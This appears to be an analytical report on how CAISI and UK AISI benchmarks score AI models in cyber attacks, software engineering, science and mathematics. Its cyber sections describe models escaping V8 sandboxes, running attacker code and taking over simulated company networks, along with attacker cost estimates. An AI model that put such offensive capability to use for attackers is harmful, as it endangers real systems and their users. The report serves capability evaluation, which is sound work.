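The budgets also differ. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, CAISI limited how much text a model could read and write. On ExploitBench, it limited the model to 300 messages, so thinking longer before each message did not use up more of the budget.

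GPT-5.5's five-point lead on CTF-Archive-Diamond could also be luck. CAISI reports a standard error of nearly three points for each model's score, so the standard error of the difference is about four points if the errors are independent. The lead is only slightly larger than that. Mythos Preview's 16-point lead on ExploitBench is about ten times its standard error.

Lee and Brumley's own results are a cleaner test, because they allow a comparison of scoring rules on the same tasks and the same runs. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 41, on which six of their nine models reached each stage:

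| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Got outside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview ranks first under every definition of success, but second place depends on the definition. GPT-5.5 is ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro if triggering the flaw counts as success, and behind it if success requires gaining some control inside the sandbox. The two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, also swap places. If success requires running the attacker's code, every model except Mythos Preview scores zero.

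*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) uses a different threshold. It reports the share of runs that reach tier 2 or tier 1, because several public models reach tier 3 but have difficulty getting further.

The best scoring rule depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An official worried about criminals taking over browsers should look first at how often a model runs its own code in the browser. But that number can stay at zero through several generations of models and then rise suddenly. Partial credit gives earlier warning, although it also rewards progress that an attacker can't use yet.

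### Attacks on a simulated network

A *cyber range* is a simulated network that experts build with flaws for an attacker to find. The Last Ones, one of the ranges UK AISI uses, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, and testers record how far it gets and whether it finishes.

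In July 2026, the British and American testers used The Last Ones and ExploitBench to assess Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 before the company was due to release its weights. They could run only a few evaluations because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3's place on CAISI's combined cyber scale was therefore based on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error was unusually wide.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Kimi K3 didn't run its own code on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. Counting only full successes would have given Kimi K3 a zero and hidden its improvement over GLM-5.2.

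On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If the average covers those ten attempts, the other nine ended at around step 15 on average. In earlier tests, the two most reliable models completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it twice.

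The same model failed completely at the hardest part of ExploitBench but could sometimes take over a whole simulated company. These results are compatible because ExploitBench requires one very difficult piece of work against software that Google has spent years hardening, while The Last Ones requires a long series of steps against a weakly defended network. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, vulnerable company systems on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access.

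Long attacks also magnify small differences in reliability. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model that succeeded at each step 93% of the time would finish about one attempt in ten, while a model that succeeded 99% of the time would finish about seven in ten. Real steps vary in difficulty and models can often retry them, but the same effect can make the number of completed attacks jump after a modest improvement.

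Unlike separate challenges, the steps come in sequence, so if a model gets stuck at step 12, the evaluation can't measure whether it could have done step 20. The average number of steps completed may therefore reflect one obstacle more than the model's general skill.

The choice between short tasks and ranges can also affect how advanced a model looks. In UK AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on narrow tasks, but only like Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on ranges. This is why UK AISI put GLM-5.2's cyber lag at four to seven months instead of giving one number.

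### Why GLM-5.2 has more than one score

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report, but 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3, published later that month. Neither report explains the difference. The most likely reason is that the first figure averages separate attempts, while the second combines the best results from several attempts.

Lee and Brumley run each task three times and credit the model with every flag it earned in any run. If a model earns three, four and five flags, its average is four, but its combined result is at least five. The combined result measures what a model can do if an attacker keeps trying, while the average measures what to expect from one try.

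Other testers' results fit this explanation. Z.ai also combined three runs, according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*. It got 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Japan's AI Safety Institute ran each task once and got 21.0%, a figure from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

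The match isn't perfect. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% in CAISI's test and 32.6% in the Japanese institute's, so the number of attempts can't be the only difference between the tests. The gap may exist because CAISI tested Opus 4.8 with some safeguards off, or because CAISI's version of ExploitBench prompts a model to continue when it stalls.

Such prompts can greatly improve or worsen a model's results. In Lee and Brumley's tests, they raised the number of tasks on which GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox from 13 to 22. They lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's number from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended early with technical failures.

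### GLM-5.3 and the end of ExploitBench's range

On 17 September 2026 CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities. CAISI called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers also found a large improvement:

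| Tester | How it counted attempts | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute, first try | one per task | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Japan's institute, corrected setup | one per task | 21.0% | 52.1% |
| Z.ai | three per task, combined | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| CAISI, September | best of three | not reported | about 61% |

CAISI's result for GLM-5.3 was about 9.8 flags out of 16, or about 61%, according to 日本時事新聞. That is higher than Mythos Preview's 57.2% in July, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is better. If the July scores are averages over single attempts, as they seem to be, Mythos Preview's best-of-three score would be higher than 57.2%.

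The Japanese institute's first result for GLM-5.3 was badly wrong. The model appeared far worse than its predecessor because it submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. After the testers changed three settings that control how the model's earlier reasoning is passed back to it, every task received a score, but they couldn't tell which change mattered most. A staged benchmark can give partial credit only for work that a model submits, so a very low score may reflect a faulty setup rather than a lack of ability.

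In the corrected run, GLM-5.3 reached the top tier on eight tasks, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. It gained at least some control inside the sandbox on 31 tasks, compared with 19 for Opus 4.8 and 5 for GLM-5.2. On 2 October, the institute had reported that open-weight models' ability to write advanced exploits was still limited. It based that conclusion on GLM-5.2 and published the new results four weeks later.

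ExploitBench is already too easy for the strongest models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in early September, up from 78.5% for the company's previous model, according to Eatransform's *OpenAIのGPT-6 Astra、脆弱性の攻撃コード化ベンチマークで満点100%を記録* (2026). When Lee and Brumley published the benchmark less than four months earlier, the best publicly available models couldn't reliably escape the sandbox. ExploitBench can still separate weaker models, including many open-weight ones, but it can't measure how far the strongest models' abilities exceed what it tests.

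### What the tasks leave out

UK AISI and CAISI list several ways in which The Last Ones is easier than a real attack. The most obvious is that nobody is defending the network, so the model can carry on uninterrupted. In a real company, security staff might notice the intruder at step 10, disconnect the machine and change the passwords.

The range also doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. A model can try hundreds of passwords or scan every machine and lose only some of its budget. A careful attacker would avoid doing this, so the range may reward habits that would get an intruder caught. Testers could subtract points for each alert or end the attempt after a certain number, but they would have to decide how attentive the imaginary defenders are.

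The third difference is that the designers build a usable path into the network, though the model may not know the route. A real attacker may spend weeks on a network that has no usable way in. Designers also make capture-the-flag challenges solvable, and ExploitBench goes further by giving the model the flaw's location.

ExploitBench is more realistic in other respects, since it uses real software with its normal defences switched on. But it tests V8 by itself, and a complete browser has further layers of protection. The Japanese institute warns that taking over V8 in the test doesn't mean a model could take over a user's computer. It also notes that the flaws are public, so a model may have seen analyses of them, or working exploits, during training.

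UK AISI has since built harder ranges. They include real-time antivirus software, signed network traffic and patched machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro completed one of them in three of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in two. A difference of one attempt is no evidence that either is better, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) sensibly treats them as equals. Neither completed the institute's hardest range, which OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had already beaten, as Kovacs (2026) reported on 2 December in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

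These additions only partly address the objection, because antivirus software can block an attack automatically but doesn't investigate, guess what the intruder wants or set a trap, as a human defender might.

The tests can also underestimate what a model could do for an attacker. Testers set a budget and usually give every model the same tools, while someone who downloads an open-weight model can supply better tools, more information and as many attempts as they can afford. At the Japanese institute's estimated price, one attempt at all 41 ExploitBench tasks with GLM-5.3 cost about $679, or less than $17 per task. An attacker interested in a single flaw could therefore try to exploit it dozens of times for less than $1,000.

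## How are software engineering tasks built and scored?

CAISI uses two benchmarks to test software engineering. In SWE-Bench Verified, the model has to repair real faults that programmers have already reported and fixed in public software. In PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, the model has to rewrite whole programs in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about seven points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified and 34 points below it on PortBench.

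### One repair from start to finish

The problems in SWE-Bench Verified come from 12 repositories on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and report faults. A repository contains a program's files and a history of the changes to them. One of the 12 is Django, software for building websites in Python.

Somebody reported that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. The cause was a dollar sign in the pattern that Django used to check names. In Python, a dollar sign at the end of a pattern matches the end of the text but also matches just before a final line break. The model receives the report and a copy of Django from before the repair. It has to find the pattern, which appears twice in one file, and replace each dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only the very end of the text.

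The scoring program then runs two groups of tests on the changed code. The first group failed on the old code and should now pass, such as a test of a name with a line break at the end. The second group passed on the old code and should still pass, such as a test of an ordinary name. The model has no access to the tests and gets credit only if all of them pass, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

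### What CAISI counts

SWE-Bench Verified has 500 problems, but CAISI uses 489 and doesn't explain why. The other 11 probably didn't run reliably on its computers. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes this as a common problem, caused for example by tests that need internet access. Epoch AI uses 484 problems when it runs the benchmark, and Anthropic used 489 for one of its earlier models. The missing problems can't change a score much. If GPT-5.5 had failed all 11, its score would have fallen from 81% to 79%.

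The meaning of the percentage is less clear. In May CAISI described its scores as the percentage of tasks solved, but in July it said it reported the percentage of relevant test cases passed. These rules can give very different results. Suppose a task has two tests that check whether the fault is fixed and 98 that check whether the rest of the code still works. A model that changes nothing would pass 98% of the tests without solving the task.

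The standard errors suggest that CAISI gives no partial credit. If each of 489 problems is either solved or not, a score of 81.0% has a standard error of √(0.81 × 0.19 / 489), or 1.8 percentage points. CAISI reports that error for GPT-5.5, and the formula also reproduces its figures for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. Partial credit would normally make the errors smaller. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI reports an error of 2.8 points where the formula gives 2.0, so it may have tested that model on only about 250 of the problems.

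CAISI also warns that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), the scaffold and the token budget. DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro, according to figures collected by the research firm SemiAnalysis, while CAISI measured 74%. Epoch AI's scores rose significantly when it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, which supports CAISI's explanation.

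DeepSeek's and CAISI's scores for V4 Pro differ by about as much as CAISI's scores for V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. Comparing DeepSeek's score for V4 Pro with CAISI's score for GPT-5.5 would therefore make the two models look equally good.

### Flawed tests and remembered answers

OpenAI created SWE-Bench Verified in 2024 by asking software engineers to review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping 500. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-Bench Verified scores.

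The first was that many of the tests were unfair. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. In one, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentions that name, so a model that repairs the fault correctly and chooses another name fails. In another, the description covers one fault but the tests check the repair of three.

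The second reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark, and each could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the two-line repair for the username problem when given only the problem's ID.

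A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 flawed ones would score about 84%. CAISI measured 87.1% for Opus 4.8 and 89.6% for Mythos Preview, so both probably passed some of the flawed problems. They may have reproduced the published repairs from their training data, or their code may have happened to meet the tests' requirements.

The highest achievable score is uncertain because reviewers disagree about what makes a problem unfair. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the problems were invalid, while OpenAI's audit implies at least 16%. OpenAI's evidence also shows that models had seen some answers, but it doesn't show how many points this added to their scores. CAISI still used the benchmark in July.

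### What the alternatives measure

OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. According to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), it has longer tasks of the same general kind, including 731 public ones, in four programming languages. The best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, as before, and others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass.

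Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, also found that SWE-Bench Pro's scoring programs rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE, VentureBeat reported. Datacurve has an obvious interest in this comparison, and it used a language model to judge which solutions were correct. But OpenAI's audit also found scoring errors in SWE-Bench Pro, even though OpenAI had recommended the benchmark.

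DeepSWE has 113 tasks in five programming languages. The tasks were written from scratch, so there were no published solutions for models to memorise before the benchmark's release. Handwritten tests check what the program does. Stanford AIMS's *ProgramBench* gives the model a program's documentation and its compiled form, which a computer can run but people can't easily read. The model has to write code that behaves the same way, and its score is the share of behavioural tests that the new program passes.

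### PortBench and Breakpoint

PortBench is similar to ProgramBench, but the model can read the original code. CAISI built it from command-line tools, programs that people run by typing a command. Suppose the original is a Python tool that counts the words in a file, and the model has to rewrite it in Rust, another programming language. The scoring program might run the new version on 50 hidden cases, such as an empty file, a file with accented letters and a file that doesn't exist. If the new version gives the right result in 39 of them, the model scores 78% on that task.

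Tests like these avoid some of the flaws in SWE-Bench Verified. If they check only the program's output for a given input, it doesn't matter what the model names its functions. The original tool also defines the correct behaviour, so a vague description matters less.

As on ExploitBench, though, partial credit can hide how much a model finished. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) reports that the best agent on its 20 long programming tasks completed only 16.7% of them but scored 50.7% with partial credit.

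In early December, NIST's list of CAISI's publications still did not include the promised description of PortBench. CAISI has not said how many tools PortBench contains, how long they are or which languages it uses. It says it reports the "maximum percentage" of hidden tests passed, which may mean the best score among several versions that a model submits, but it doesn't say so.

PortBench has at most about 120 tasks, and probably fewer, if CAISI calculated its standard errors in the usual way. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench with a standard error of 4.5 points. If every task had ended in complete success or complete failure, an error that large would imply about 120 tasks. Any partial credit would make the scores vary less, so the same error would imply fewer tasks.

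CAISI previously used Breakpoint alongside SWE-Bench Verified and now classes it as a historical benchmark. *Breakpoint* (Hariharan, Girit and colleagues, 2025) created new faults by damaging working software, rather than collecting old ones. Its 930 tasks came from 30 Python repositories. In some, the researchers deleted the body of a function (a named piece of code that does one job) and told the model which function to rewrite. In others, a second language model planted a subtle error, and the model being tested was told only that something was wrong and which tests were failing. The tested model earned credit only if all the tests passed again.

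This method lets evaluators make tasks harder by damaging longer functions, functions that more of the program depends on, or several functions at once. The best models solved up to 55% of the easiest tasks but none of those with four related errors. Because the faults are new, no fixes for them have been published. But the original functions are still on GitHub, so a model could remember the undamaged code.

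### Why the gap is wider on PortBench

CAISI's May and July reports give scores on both benchmarks for seven models, in per cent:

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 90 | 80 |
| Opus 4.8 | 87 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81 | 78 |
| Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's 34-point deficit to GPT-5.5 on PortBench is almost six times its standard error, so luck can't explain it.

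Contamination is the most obvious possible explanation because SWE-Bench Verified is public and PortBench is not, but it explains the pattern only if it helped V4 Pro more than GPT-5.5. OpenAI found its evidence of contamination in American models. If DeepSeek and OpenAI had both trained on the answers to the same extent, both scores would be too high and the gap between them might hardly change.

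The bottom three rows of the table make this less likely. GLM-5.2 shows almost the same drop as V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, and GPT-5.4 mini comes from the same company as GPT-5.5. It would be quite a coincidence if contamination had inflated all three scores by almost the same amount.

The results on DeepSWE are less favourable to DeepSeek. When the benchmark came out in May 2026, GPT-5.5 ranked first, while V4 Pro scored 8% and GPT-5.4 mini 24%, according to ChatAI's *DeepSWE Is a New Coding Agent Benchmark*. V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini were almost equal on SWE-Bench Verified, so the gap on these new tasks is some evidence that V4 Pro's SWE-Bench Verified score was inflated. By August an updated V4 Pro had reached 62.7% on a revised DeepSWE, according to a table that Z.ai published with *GLM-5.3*.

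Greater difficulty explains more of the pattern. Epoch AI found that most tasks in SWE-Bench Verified are simple bug fixes. If 84% of the problems are sound and neither model solved any of the flawed ones, GPT-5.5 failed about 3% of the sound problems and V4 Pro about 12%. That is four times the failure rate, but only a few points' difference in score because the test has so few hard problems. A stronger model can lead by much more on PortBench. Program size probably matters as well. In *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), a public benchmark in which agents also translate whole programs, agents passed nearly all the tests on small programs but only 15.3% on large ones.

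SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench probably reward somewhat different skills, unless Opus 4.8 remembered more of SWE-Bench Verified's public answers. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by six points on SWE-Bench Verified but lost by 17 on PortBench. If PortBench were just a harder version of the same test, the better model should still win. SWE-Bench Verified involves finding faults in large Python programs, while PortBench involves planning a new program in another language. Models' skills also don't carry over fully between languages. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 63% of SWE-Bench Verified, which is all in Python, but 43% of a similar benchmark in nine languages, according to SWE-bench, the project that published the second benchmark. The tasks in the nine-language benchmark may also have been harder.

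CAISI's budget of weighted tokens per task was also twice as large on PortBench as on SWE-Bench Verified. A larger budget can't by itself make a model do worse, but it can widen the gap between models if one uses it better. Even the PortBench budget may have been too small for some models to finish a whole program. CAISI could settle this by reporting how often each model ran out of tokens, or by repeating PortBench with a larger budget.

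The most likely explanation is that SWE-Bench Verified has too few hard, sound problems left to show the full difference between these models, and that GPT-5.5 is particularly good at the kind of work PortBench requires. V4 Pro's 44% on PortBench is not a good reason for a company that wants small Python repairs to reject the model, but it matters much more to a company that wants to move an old system to a new language.

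### What hidden tests miss

Even good tests check only the behaviour their writers thought of. Epoch AI points out that a model's change can pass every test and still introduce a fault elsewhere. Missed faults may therefore inflate scores on SWE-Bench Verified, while unfair tests may lower them.

Passing tests is also weak evidence of *maintainability*, how easily people can understand and change the code later. For example, if an online shop calculates sales tax in six places, a model might repair the calculation by pasting the same 20 lines into each. The tests would pass, but when the tax rules changed, a programmer would have to find and edit all six copies. On PortBench, a model could translate a Python tool into Rust line by line and produce working code that Rust programmers wouldn't want to maintain. A human reviewer would object to both solutions, but the scoring program would give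 them full marks.

Tests can also miss security flaws. A test might check that a customer can log in with the right password and can't with the wrong one. The code can pass both checks while storing every password unencrypted, or while letting an attacker run database commands through the username box. Evaluators can write tests for known weaknesses like these, but CAISI describes neither of its software benchmarks as measuring the security of the code.

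Some faults may also depend on how the user words a request. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* connected security flaws in code written by DeepSeek's model to politically sensitive content in the prompt. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits from such findings. But if the effect is real, ordinary bug reports from projects like Django probably wouldn't reveal it.

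## How are science, abstract reasoning and mathematics scored?

Most problems in CAISI's science and mathematics benchmarks have one correct answer, so scoring them doesn't require writing hidden tests or grading half-finished programs. But a grader can still reject a right answer because of how the model wrote it, or accept a lucky guess. The table combines the results CAISI published in May 2026 with those in its July report. Scores are in per cent, with the number of tasks in brackets.

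| Model | GPQA-Diamond (198) | FrontierScience (100) | ARC-AGI-2 (120) | OTIS-AIME 2025 (30) | PUMaC 2024 (55) | SMT 2025 (58) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5 | 79.0 | 79 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 98.7 |
| Mythos Preview | 92.9 | 83.0 | – | 99.5 | 97.7 | 95.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 90.9 | 79.5 | – | 97.1 | 97.3 | 95.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 91 | 72 | 63 | 92 | 95 | 94 |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.4 | 74.5 | – | 98.6 | 95.5 | 97.8 |
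| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.4 | 73.5 | 46 | 97.1 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 87 | 74 | – | 90 | 93 | 92 |

GPQA-Diamond and FrontierScience cover science, ARC-AGI-2 covers abstract reasoning, and the last three columns give scores from high-school mathematics contests. ARC-AGI-2 separates the models far better than the contests do. GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, but the two models scored the same on PUMaC 2024.

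### Multiple choice

Each GPQA-Diamond question has four options. The model picks one, and a program compares its letter with the answer key. The program can record the wrong letter. For example, if a model writes "B is tempting, but the answer is C", a program that takes the first letter it finds would record B.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 questions in the original GPQA. Other experts in the same fields answered 65% correctly. Skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. The Diamond subset contains the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

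This selection makes errors in the answer key less likely, because two experts had to agree with the question's writer. But it also makes models hard to compare with people. The experts' 65% is for all 448 questions, while on the Diamond questions the expert checkers were right by definition. A score of 90% on GPQA-Diamond therefore does not mean that a model beats experts by 25 points.

Guessing also brings models' scores closer together. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions without guessing and guesses blindly on the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On that assumption, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 90.4% means that it could answer about 87% of the questions without guessing, and GPT-5.5's 95.5% means that it could answer 94%. Guessing therefore shrinks a gap of nearly seven points to five. Models can often rule out an option or two before guessing, which narrows the gap further.

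### Another model as the judge

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) introduced a harder science benchmark after OpenAI's models rose from 39% to 92% on GPQA in two years. Its Olympiad track consists of new problems written by 42 former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads. The problems are not multiple choice, so a blind guess almost never succeeds.

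The answers are numbers, formulas or short phrases, which a model can write in many ways. In one physics problem, the key gives an object's position as −*R*[1 + (5/12)*α*]. A model that writes −*R* − 5*αR*/12 is also right, but a program that compares the text would mark it wrong. Algebra software could check that the two formulas are equal. But if the answer to a biology question is "RNA polymerase elongation rate", a model might reasonably write "how fast the polymerase moves along the gene", which algebra software couldn't check. Wang and colleagues therefore give the model's answer and the key's answer to another language model, GPT-5, which decides whether they mean the same thing.

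A judge's random mistakes have little effect on a comparison between models. If the judge got 4% of its verdicts wrong, a model that answered 85 of 100 problems correctly would score about 82, and one that answered 75 correctly would score 73, so the gap would shrink from ten points to about nine.

Mistakes that favour one model are more serious. A lenient judge might accept "polymerase activity" for the biology question, which would help a model that gives vague answers but not one that gives specific answers. A judge might also grade its own developer's models more leniently, although short answers leave less room for this than essays do. CAISI reports that a model graded the answers but doesn't name it. CAISI could address both concerns by naming the judge and publishing how often it agreed with human graders on a sample.

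When OpenAI selected the problems, the writers revised or discarded those that its internal models could already solve. Wang and colleagues expect this to bias the benchmark against those models. GPT-5.5 is newer than those models, so it's unclear how much this affected its score.

Scores also depend on how much a model reasons. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.2's lowest score on the Olympiad track was 67.5%, and it scored 77.1% when it used more text to reason. That 9.6-point difference is larger than the 5.5 points between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in CAISI's results, where both models ran at their highest reasoning settings.

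### Puzzles that need an exact answer

ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles made of coloured grids (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). The model sees usually two to five pairs of grids in which an unstated rule has turned one grid into the other. It then has to apply the rule to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to stack shapes at the side of the grid, and the colour of their outlines determines which side. The puzzles require no specialist knowledge, and each has a different rule.

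The scoring program compares the model's grid with the correct one. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, counts an answer as correct only if its size, colours and positions all match. A grid can have 900 cells, and a single wrong one means no credit. ARC Prize also describes a softer measure, the percentage of correct cells, but this can be misleading. If a rule changes only 20 cells out of 900, a model that copies the original grid scores almost 98% without understanding the rule.

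Exact-match scoring can also penalise a sensible answer, because a puzzle's few examples may fit more than one rule. ARC Prize allows two attempts at each test grid partly for this reason. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a forum post, argues that some puzzles might still have several valid answers, and its author predicted that no model would ever score above 95%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, so this problem probably affects few puzzles.

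CAISI's scores are not directly comparable with ARC Prize's. Some puzzles have more than one test grid. Under the official rules (ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*), the score is an average over test grids, whereas CAISI averages over puzzles. Suppose a test has 70 puzzles with one test grid and 30 with two. A model solves 63 of the single-grid puzzles and one of the two grids in each of the others:

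- The official method gives 93 grids out of 130, or 72%.
- An average over puzzles gives 78% if a half-solved puzzle earns half a point.
- An average over puzzles gives 63% if a half-solved puzzle earns nothing.

CAISI doesn't say how it treats half-solved puzzles. The example is extreme, and CAISI used the same method for every model, so the averaging is very unlikely to explain the 33-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the averaging could easily mislead someone who compares a CAISI score with one from ARC Prize's leaderboard.

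Chollet and colleagues report that each puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two members of the public. People sometimes shorten this to a human score of 100%, but the forum post estimates from the same data that the average tester solved at most about 53% of the semi-private puzzles. By that standard, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 did better than the average person, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly worse. The testers had 90 minutes and received $5 for each puzzle they solved, so they had a reason to skip the hard ones.

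Models have improved very quickly on these puzzles. In May 2025 the best model scored 3%. By November 2026 the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all passed 93%. ARC-AGI-2 could still distinguish weaker models from these, with DeepSeek's best score at 78.1%, for V4.1 Flash in October. ARC Prize's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the static puzzles with small games. OpenAI's best score on it rose from 7.8% in early July to 99.95% at the start of September.

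### Mathematics near the maximum

CAISI drew its three mathematics benchmarks from a practice version of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the Princeton University Mathematics Competition and the Stanford Math Tournament. It left out Princeton and Stanford problems that included diagrams. The models submit final answers, not proofs, so a model can get full credit by working out a few small cases and spotting a pattern, without checking that the pattern continues.

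OTIS-AIME 2025 is the easiest to grade because all its answers are whole numbers. If an answer is a fraction or a root, the grader has to recognise equivalent forms, such as 3/4 and 0.75 or √8 and 2√2. Even with whole numbers, the grader has to find the answer in the model's text. A model might end with "So the total is 42, as we saw in step 3", and a program that takes the last number would record 3 instead of 42.

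This may be why GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without its developer's prompt. The prompt tells the model to give an explanation, then a short final answer, then its confidence as a percentage. The separate line for the final answer probably made the answer easier to grade, but having to write an explanation may also have led the model to work more carefully.

A change of that size can reorder the models, because the five in the July report average between 96.4% and 98.4% across the three contests. GLM-5.2 ranked third of the five on OTIS-AIME 2025 with the prompt. Without it, the model would have scored roughly 89–94% and come last.

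The other models may not have had the same prompt. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have the same contest scores in July as in May, allowing for rounding, so CAISI probably reused its May results for them. Those results predate GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. The comparison may still be fair, because those two models may not have needed help with the format. CAISI could check by running every model with and without the prompt.

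Mythos Preview's last place on SMT 2025 in July is also weak evidence, because its score of 95.0% has a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with about one point for the other four models. CAISI seems to have given Mythos Preview a much shorter version of the test. Its score and standard error are consistent with 38 correct answers in 40 attempts, while the other models' results are consistent with 232 attempts, or four at each of the 58 problems.

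As recently as December 2025, OTIS-AIME 2025 and SMT 2025 separated the models well in CAISI's results. The contests can still show that GPT-5.4 mini is weaker than GPT-5.5, but not how much harder a problem GPT-5.5 could solve.

### What would measure research-level mathematics?

In 2026 AI systems solved problems far harder than those in any school contest. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI (2026) reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. On 2 December Anthropic published a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the counterexample, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026).

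These results show how much mathematical ability the contests are too easy to measure. A model that scores 100% on OTIS-AIME 2025 might be unable to prove anything new, or it might be able to settle a famous conjecture. The results don't show how the models in CAISI's table would do at research, because the companies used other models.

*Computer-checked proofs* would remove the need for a judge. The evaluator writes a statement in a formal language such as Lean, the model writes a proof in that language, and a program checks every step. The model gets no credit for guessing the final answer, and the proof can be any length. Computers checked both of the 2026 results above. An evaluator could use statements ranging from university exercises to recent theorems, so that weaker models would also get useful scores.

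The main risk is an error in the statement. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. If the evaluator forgot the word "positive", a model could disprove the statement in one line with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The program would accept this because it checks only the proof, not whether the statement is what the evaluator meant. A formal test also measures skill in Lean, so a model with the right idea could fail because it writes Lean badly.

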